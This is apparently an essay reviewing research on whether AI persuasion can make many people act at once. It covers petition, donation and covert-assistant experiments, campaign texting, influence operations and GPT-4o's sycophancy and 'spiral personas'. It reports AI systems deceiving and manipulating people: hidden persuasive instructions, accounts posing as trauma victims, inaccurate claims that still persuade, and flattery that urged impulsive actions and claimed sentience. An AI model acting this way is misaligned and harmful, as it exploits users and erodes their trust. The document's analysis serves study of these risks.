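In their second experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues gave the AI one of eight strategies. In one, it tried to arouse empathy and outrage, and in another, it asked people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. With "commitment escalation", the AI led people from shared values to an explicit pledge. With "implementation intentions", it had them plan when, where and how they would act. Another strategy was to supply facts about the issue, and a combined strategy let the AI choose freely among all the techniques.

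All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7 percentage points, implementation intentions by 21.2 and commitment escalation by 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points, although they were among the best ways to change attitudes. Similarly, in the first experiment, the prompt to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but both kinds of prompt raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points.

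The researchers also tested the mismatch across all the versions of the AI they had tried, by correlating each version's effect on attitudes with its effect on behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differs detectably from zero. But with only eight strategies, the second correlation's 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to explain. The correlations therefore don't prove that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated, but they do mean that an operator or regulator can't tell from a study of attitudes alone which AI system is best at getting people to act.

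The AI also changed some people's minds and mobilized others. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. This analysis was exploratory. The researchers checked whether strong supporters showed little attitude change only because they were already at the top of the scale, and found that this did not account for the pattern.

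An operator who wants many people to act may therefore do better by finding people who already agree than by arguing with those who don't. This makes the task easier for popular causes, since no one has to change their mind, but it limits how many people an operator can mobilize for an unpopular one.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In most of the conversations, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and the participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

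| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

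The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). So the AI was not much better than a champion debater at choosing what to say, at least within 50 words. But even at human speed, an AI could hold a million conversations at once, which no team of canvassers could do, and that matters more for synchronized behaviour than a lead of four or five points.

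The last experiment in the series measured donations to Save the Children. Participants talked, typically for ten minutes, to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity from 2016 to 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The average gift was 6.6 pence higher than in a control group among people who talked to a canvasser, and 21.3 pence higher among those who talked to the AI.

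The AI did more than three times as well as the canvassers, but the sums were tiny. Its 1,528 conversations brought in about £325 more than the same number of control conversations would have. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost around £2, more than nine times what the AI added to the average gift. In AppcoUK's earlier work for the charity, donors had given an average of £36.50 each, and giving up part of a bonus received minutes earlier is much easier than making a donation of that size. The AI's lead may also partly reflect the format, since typing to strangers may not be what canvassers do best.

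Nobody repeated the donation experiment with a slower AI, so it isn't clear whether sheer volume explains this lead too. The petition results give some reason to doubt that it does, because facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures. But the AI in the donation experiment had instructions to use a different kind of fact, about what each gift would achieve.

### What personalization adds

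The largest test of personalization comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Some of the models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also learned to use details such as age, gender and party affiliation. Personalization added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5, an increase of about a twentieth. No single method of personalization added more than one point. Other changes to the AI did more:

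| Change | Gain in effect on attitudes (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model, trained to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

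Much of the AI's persuasiveness seems to depend on how many factual claims it makes. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true to persuade. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

An AI that knows nothing about someone in advance can still respond to what that person types. An electrician who is worried about the price of tools, for example, will probably mention it. The 0.43-point figure for personalization therefore measures what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the user. Some of the advantage of a conversation over a written message may also come from this kind of tailoring.

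Other researchers have found larger gains. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones. A profile might matter more in a written message than in a conversation, because the reader can't reply. Yet *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also tested written messages and found that GPT-4's tailored political messages did no better than its generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their null result, from one model and one way of prompting it, does not show that personalization can't work.

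The best-known evidence in favour of tailoring has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other details, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, its advantage was 22 percent and could have been due to chance. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them, but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* because they had miscalculated that comparison. The estimated gain from the details is 49 percent, with a confidence interval from a 3 percent loss to a 128 percent gain, so personalization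 may have helped a lot or not at all.

Nearly all of these studies measured attitudes, which are a poor guide to behaviour. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured how much people gave. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six charity appeals and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Appeals that matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity did no better than generic ones in the first experiment. In the second, they received 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic appeals, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Appeals written for someone unlike the reader reduced donations in the first experiment, so personalizing appeals with poor data could be less effective than not personalizing them.

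*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a similar gap between people's opinions and their decisions. An AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario that was new to all 407 participants. Participants tended to side with the assistant even when it had not adapted its advice to them. The features that changed the assistant's persuasiveness had no detectable effect on how much participants relied on it.

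Overall, the evidence suggests that using personal data makes AI slightly more persuasive but may not make people any more likely to act. An operator could probably get most of the effect without it, by giving every copy of the AI the same short instruction and letting each conversation develop on its own.

### Whether persuaded people pass it on

The petition and donation experiments followed only the people who had talked to the AI. If those people also spread its message, the total effect would be larger by the multiplier that Facebook's voting experiment suggests. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a first step in that spread in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it.

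In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Three of the four AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points out of 100 when they argued for it. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief in it fell.

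Willingness to post changed much less. The share of people who would probably publish a post supporting the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after talking to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and 4 after Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant. When the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a supportive post fell by 23.9 points, and the share willing to publish a critical one rose by 22.2.

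Each model argued each side with only about 160 participants, so a real increase of eight or nine points could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. In conversations where the AI did as instructed, debunking changed the posts about three times as much as promotion did. Promotion therefore probably affected what people would share, but much less than its effect on belief would suggest.

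Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, an AI could persuade many people of a dubious claim without the claim spreading much further, because most of them would keep it to themselves. The finding may not apply to a petition against child poverty, which few people would be embarrassed to mention. Nobody in the experiment posted anything, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

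### Many requests at the same time

All these experiments paid people for their attention, and many people might not hold such conversations unpaid. The effects may be far smaller outside surveys, as the title of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, indicates. Participants also had little to lose. Signing a petition takes a minute and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs pennies, whereas someone who withdraws savings or faces riot police risks much more. Effects on signing are therefore weak evidence of how many people would do either.

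Participants also could not see what others had done. This probably matters little for a petition, since each signature counts by itself, but it could matter a great deal for a strike.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested conversations that a second AI agent joined as another person to be persuaded. When that agent accepted the argument partway through, participants became more willing to accept it too. The experiment measured attitudes, not actions, but it suggests that an AI playing another person may influence a user even when no real crowd is present.

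Even a large effect that is the same for everyone only raises the average number who act, unless the conversations happen at the same time. Suppose an AI talks once to each of the million people in the earlier example, and each conversation raises the chance of phoning the legislator by 1.28 percentage points, a tenth of the smaller petition effect. That adds 12,800 calls. Spread evenly over a year, they come to 35 a day, which nobody would notice because chance alone typically moves the office's daily count by about 100. If all the conversations take place on one morning and people call straight away, the office gets 22,800 calls that day instead of 10,000.

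The first petition experiment was a small example of AI persuasion making people act in step. About 6,400 people talked to the persuasive AI, which produced roughly 820 extra signatures, or about 100 for each of the eight petitions. All of them came within six days because the researchers collected data for only that long.

Conversations spread over a year also wouldn't produce a large group ready to act on one day, because the effects fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect on attitudes remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more. An operator would have to reach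 people shortly before they were meant to act, or keep reminding them.

An AI could also suggest the same time to everyone, such as Tuesday at noon, since the implementation-intentions strategy already gets people to decide when and where they will act. In the petition experiments, however, the page to sign appeared as soon as the conversation ended, so participants had no time to forget or change their minds. The results therefore don't show how many people would still act after a delay.

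## AI persuasion outside paid surveys

The people in the petition and donation experiments had agreed to spend several minutes on a subject the researchers chose. In ordinary life, someone may ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet and never mention politics, or delete a campaign's text message unread. So persuasion outside a survey depends first on whether people see the message at all.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

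Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured exposure and persuasion together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Participants spent at least four weeks getting used to the assistant and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. Those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences from it.

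In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. The first, of 1,106 people, kept the ordinary assistant. The second, of 1,422, got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and for only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any topics they liked.

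The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into talk about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news page and suggested questions about the economy to its home page, for all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income in at least one conversation with 60 percent of the hidden-persuasion group, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace.

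| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude effect (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The effect of hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support could easily be due to chance. Surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week and no sign that one was building.

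### Why so little got through

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who encountered such an argument, its effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

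The arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repeating them did little to increase persuasion. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict which people would give the assistant the most openings. The top third then had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

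Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because people who talked about money in the last day before the survey may differ from the rest.

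A pilot test during the settling-in weeks suggests that a hidden instruction can shift attitudes when the subject is certain to come up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference had fallen to 0.03.

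For synchronized behaviour, the timing of exposure matters as much as the total. People in the hidden-persuasion group averaged about 2.2 conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, or roughly four conversations a day for every 100 people. An operator who wanted users to act on a particular day could therefore have shown a persuasive sentence or two to about 4 percent of them that day. The others would have seen it days or weeks earlier, or not at all.

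The experiment did not ask anyone to act, so it did not directly measure behaviour. The AI also argued against each person's view, whereas the petition experiments raised signing mostly among people who already agreed. The figure of 0.034 is therefore a poor guide to how well a company could mobilize its supporters. But a request to act would be harder to hide than an opinion. An AI could mention basic income in passing during a conversation about rent, but people would probably notice if it suggested phoning a senator on Tuesday.

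Other features of the study limit what it can show about a determined company. The assistant had only a written instruction and no special training in persuasion, and its users knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. But basic income was an easy subject, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides.

### Grok and the price of reaching everyone

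An operator can get around the shortage of openings by having a chatbot raise a subject unprompted. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gives baseball and sinus treatments as examples. Users could receive the claims whatever they asked about, but the claims were so out of place that people noticed, and newspapers soon reported the episode.

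Users of the assistant in the field experiment were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13), even though it was far more discreet than the chatbot in the open conversation. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send detectably fewer messages during the eight weeks, but the weekly payments gave them a reason to continue. People who had the open conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than did people who had chatted about autumn.

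An operator who alters every conversation has to choose between reaching many people and staying hidden. Grok's altered responses reached people indiscriminately, and people noticed the alteration. The experimental assistant mostly went unnoticed, but it mentioned its subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations and did not reach 40 percent of its users.

The choice is easier when users bring up the subject themselves, but they rarely do. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, Anthropic found that 0.51 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.51 percent would still be about half a million conversations. People who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than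 average and harder to persuade. This may help an operator who wants to mobilize people, since some of these users already hold the view the operator wants them to act on.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns can contact millions of people on a day of their choosing, but they can't make them answer. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI systems to converse with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems given material the campaign has approved. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and they sometimes try to change voters' minds.

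Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, says its system answers within 30 seconds in any language. The company worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had signed up about half of them by July. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must say in the first message if the voter is dealing with a virtual assistant.

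Reported response rates to AI campaign messages range from about 0.9 to 10 percent, and the highest figure comes from a firm that sells AI texting. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a CBS News report of one campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters before the April election and got just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9 percent. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of people respond.

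Santalucia also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or only about one conversation per 100 texts. That could still fit a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent if each person got several texts. At that rate, the conversations would come from 200,000 to 600,000 people, who would have received roughly 4 to 12 texts each.

These rates limit what AI canvassing could achieve. Suppose a campaign texts a million people asking them to sign a petition. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, 17,000 would reply. If the AI raised signing among them by 19.7 percentage points, as it did in the more successful petition experiment, about 3,350 people would sign who otherwise would not have.

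| Reply rate | Replies per million people texted | Extra signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 9,100 | 1,800 |
| 1.7% (campaign cited by Tadepalli) | 17,000 | 3,350 |
| 5% (Vector Political, low) | 50,000 | 9,850 |
| 10% (Vector Political, high) | 100,000 | 19,700 |

Most of these people would not have a conversation like the one in the experiment, which lasted about seven minutes. Santalucia says that 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. If the texts affect only this group, the 3,350 signatures fall to between 335 and 670. People who answer a campaign may also be keener than average, and so more likely to sign without any persuasion.

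The calculation leaves out people who read the first message, act on it and never write back. There are probably some, because ordinary political texts can slightly increase voter turnout, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. But those people would also have acted on a text that a human wrote, so their actions are not evidence of what an AI conversation adds.

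Even at 1.7 percent, the total is 0.34 percent of the people texted. Facebook's message raised turnout by a similar amount, 0.39 percentage points. The low reply rate removes nearly all of the advantage that AI conversations had over that message in the petition experiment.

This effect is small, but it could be well synchronized. A campaign can send a million texts in one morning, and the AI can answer all the replies at once. If 3,350 of those people phoned a legislator that day instead of signing a petition, the office in the earlier example would get 13,350 calls rather than 10,000, well above the 11,000 its staff can handle. Phoning takes more effort than signing, so the real number would be lower. The campaign could probably try this only a few times before people stopped reading the texts. A voter in Cleveland told Javaid that she already received up to five political messages a day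 and found them very annoying. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it.

### Covert operations and invented crowds

Governments and their contractors also use AI to influence people without identifying themselves. OpenAI bans accounts it catches doing this and publishes reports on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed institute based in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign was elaborate, but OpenAI judged that it had reached relatively small audiences.

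Two OpenAI reports from the same year describe other methods. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a Russian one that used a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these local hires, not ChatGPT, produced much of what the centre published.

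Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is fair evidence that AI-written posts do not attract an audience on their own, but weaker evidence about AI persuasion in general. OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, and the operations it catches may be the clumsier ones. Also, most of these operations produced articles and comments for anyone to read, rather than holding long conversations with particular people.

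Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, that the accounts were more persuasive than about 98 percent of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at around the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts had an advantage over most honest users because they lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Everyone who posts an opinion on the forum has asked to hear the other side, so the result doesn't show that the accounts could have got anyone's attention elsewhere.

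In 2026 researchers warned in *Science* that swarms of AI accounts could pass for many independent people and fake a consensus. A swarm could show people a crowd that they don't see in a private conversation, for example through a few thousand accounts that all promise to join a march. Software could give each account its own history and style, so the accounts would look less like copies of one script than those in older fake networks did.

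A faked consensus would work better for some actions than for others. A bank run requires only that depositors believe others are about to withdraw, and they can't easily check whether this is true. Protesters can see how many people have turned up, and if the first few hundred find nobody else there, they may go home. The faked consensus therefore has to bring out enough real people at the start for the rest to follow.

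People also have to see the swarm's posts and care about the opinions in them. In Facebook's 2010 experiment, showing people a count of strangers who had voted made no measurable difference to turnout, while showing them pictures of friends who had voted did. A swarm would probably have to join existing groups and become familiar to their members, which takes time and gives platforms more chances to detect the accounts.

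### Why the evidence supports two readings

Tadepalli concludes that laboratory results do not carry over to the world. In experiments, people volunteer their attention, have weak opinions on the subject and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Outside experiments, persuaders have to win the attention of people who would rather be doing something else. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than one would expect when AI can hold a million conversations for almost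 nothing.

Linch is less sure and guesses that AI's overall ability to persuade, including through skills such as building relationships over time, is somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's. This guess rests more on the scarcity of visible effects than on the experiments. But Linch also argues that the experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethics rules forbid researchers to let it lie and manipulate as a real propagandist would, and because published studies lag behind the newest models.

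Even a method that works would probably have no visible effects early on. Only a few dozen campaigns had bought the service from Convos by the summer of 2026, and vendors told Javaid that their clients prefer not to discuss it. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign relied heavily on data and digital advertising while seeming to neglect them. It suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027 or later.

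Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, and Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence about AI conversations, mainly because the money was spent on other things. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that in one of these advertisements, the Texas Republican Ken Paxton used an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, to deliver remarks that Talarico had made, with some of the wording changed. Viewers watched it like any other attack advertisement and could not talk to it. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans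 also used AI to imitate groups of voters and forecast how they would react to events. Such tools help a campaign decide what to say, but they don't persuade voters directly.

The result also doesn't show what would have happened without the advertisements. Voters were reacting to the president, the economy and the war with Iran as well, and a party that expects to lose has good reason to spend more and try new methods. Without the advertisements, the Republicans might have lost by more. Judging AI persuasion by who won would lead to the opposite conclusion in Wisconsin, where the side with the chatbot won overwhelmingly. But hardly anyone would credit the chatbot for that win, given 10,000 replies in a lopsided statewide race.

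An effect of the likely size would also be too small to detect from an election result. If a party had texted every voter, 1.7 percent had replied, and the AI conversations had worked as well as in the petition experiment, they would have changed the behavior of about one voter in 300. Nobody could detect that from the result of an election where the polls were off by four points. A campaign could detect it by leaving a random part of its list untexted and checking official voting records, as Facebook's researchers did, but it would need several hundred thousand people in each group.

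## GPT-4o and similar behaviour in separate conversations

In the spring of 2025, some GPT-4o users with no obvious connection to one another began posting mystical manifestos they had written with the model and founding forums about it. Later, thousands of users campaigned against its withdrawal. Nobody at OpenAI chose this behaviour, whereas campaigns and covert operators use AI to promote something they have chosen. This is the closest natural case of one AI model influencing many people separately without anyone intending the result, but it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour the model caused.

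### A model that changed for everyone at once

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025. Each change OpenAI made to it affected millions of separate conversations.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 March 2025 | OpenAI announces an update to GPT-4o |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT begins to draw on a user's past conversations |
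| 25 April 2025 | Another update makes GPT-4o much more flattering, and OpenAI starts to withdraw it three days later |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which returns for paying users within days |
| 27 September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models when a conversation turns emotional |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

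The update of 25 April gave every user's chatbot the same unintended bias. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI blamed training that relied too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in trials liked it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One flattering reply probably does little harm, and ratings of single replies don't measure the effect of hundreds of them on one person.

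### Spiral personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) investigated reports of psychosis among chatbot users, looking by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In many of them, a chatbot had taken on a lasting persona that claimed to have "awakened". These "spiral personas", as Lopez called them, wrote about consciousness, recursion and above all spirals, and decorated their messages with alchemical symbols. Most of their users did not seem psychotic.

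In a typical case, someone with an ordinary or long-dormant Reddit account reported in April 2025 that their AI had awakened. In May the person introduced the persona on several forums and posted its manifesto. By June the two had a project, which varied between users. Some spread "seeds", prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that stored a particular persona so that they could recreate it later. Users also founded forums and Discord servers or campaigned for AI rights. By July some were posting almost nothing but text written by the AI. Lopez says the timing varied a lot and the monthly stages are partly a storytelling device.

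Writing posts and starting a forum take little effort, but they are real actions, and many of these people had apparently shown no interest in such projects before. Lopez thinks the AI often suggested the projects.

A serious weakness of the method is that nobody knows how many people Lopez's report describes, or out of how many. Lopez doesn't say how many accounts fitted the pattern. By Lopez's rough figures, ChatGPT had 190 million daily users and GPT-4o answered 65 percent of queries. If GPT-4o's share of users was similar, about 120 million people used it each day. Even if there were 10,000 spiral personas, fewer than one in 10,000 of those users would have had one.

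A search of public accounts also misses everyone who keeps a persona private. The search may also make the cases look more alike than they were, because a researcher who follows links between forums will mostly find people who share the forums' language. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group. People who post about awakened AI may be unusually interested in mysticism whether or not a chatbot has influenced them.

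### The model's tendencies and the users' prompts

The timing is the best evidence for a common cause. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the next three months, and a burst at the start of April, days after the 27 March update. Nearly all seemed to have started with ChatGPT. The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some users were upset to find that others had the same insights and accused them of copying, which suggests that they had reached those insights separately.

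The flattering version of 25 April appeared too late to have started the burst. The memory feature of 10 April was also slightly late, unless OpenAI had been testing it widely beforehand. Lopez therefore suspects the March update. But GPT-4o also became able to make images that month, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread widely. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT had added a million users in a single hour. A surge of new users would produce more spiral personas even if the model's behaviour had not changed, and Lopez does not have the rate per user needed to rule this out.

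There is also good evidence that these personas spread between users. Lopez found only a few transcripts, but in many of them the user had started with a seed they had come across. Lopez tried several seeds on GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, and about half produced a similar persona. A person could therefore pass a persona on to someone whose chatbot would not have developed one unprompted.

Most likely the model made such personas easy to start, and seeds and forums then multiplied them and made them more alike. The alchemical symbols, like the German tic patients' flying sharks, are too odd for strangers to have invented independently, but these users could have got them from the model or from each other. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whether each person had seen a seed or a forum before their own AI "awakened".

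Readers of Lopez's article disputed the comparison with parasites. One commenter argued that people who believe an AI is conscious and in trouble will naturally try to help it, much as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explained much of the behaviour, but thought the AI had also given people an inflated sense of their own importance.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, extends the comparison by arguing that what spreads is a pattern of text, so a persona can be friendly while the pattern behind it does harm. Patterns that depend on a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because the user has to stay well enough to keep coming back. Those that spread through public posts can do more damage and still spread. If this is right, distinct varieties should have appeared by late 2026. The essay treats continued uniformity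 as evidence against its view.

A comment on the essay offers a simpler explanation, based on a common cause. A model trained to win approval or hold people's attention will learn to use vague spiritual language, which works very well on some of them. This fits what OpenAI said about thumbs-up ratings, although OpenAI was explaining the update of 25 April, which came after the burst had begun.

### Inside the conversations

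Lopez mostly saw what people chose to post. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. Where the logs identify the model, 81 percent of the messages come from conversations with GPT-4o and 12 percent with GPT-5.

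The researchers had an AI model label each message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. In 37.5 percent of its messages, it attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Such percentages are probably too high, because when people checked a sample of 560 messages, their majority vote rejected 39 percent of the labels the AI had applied.

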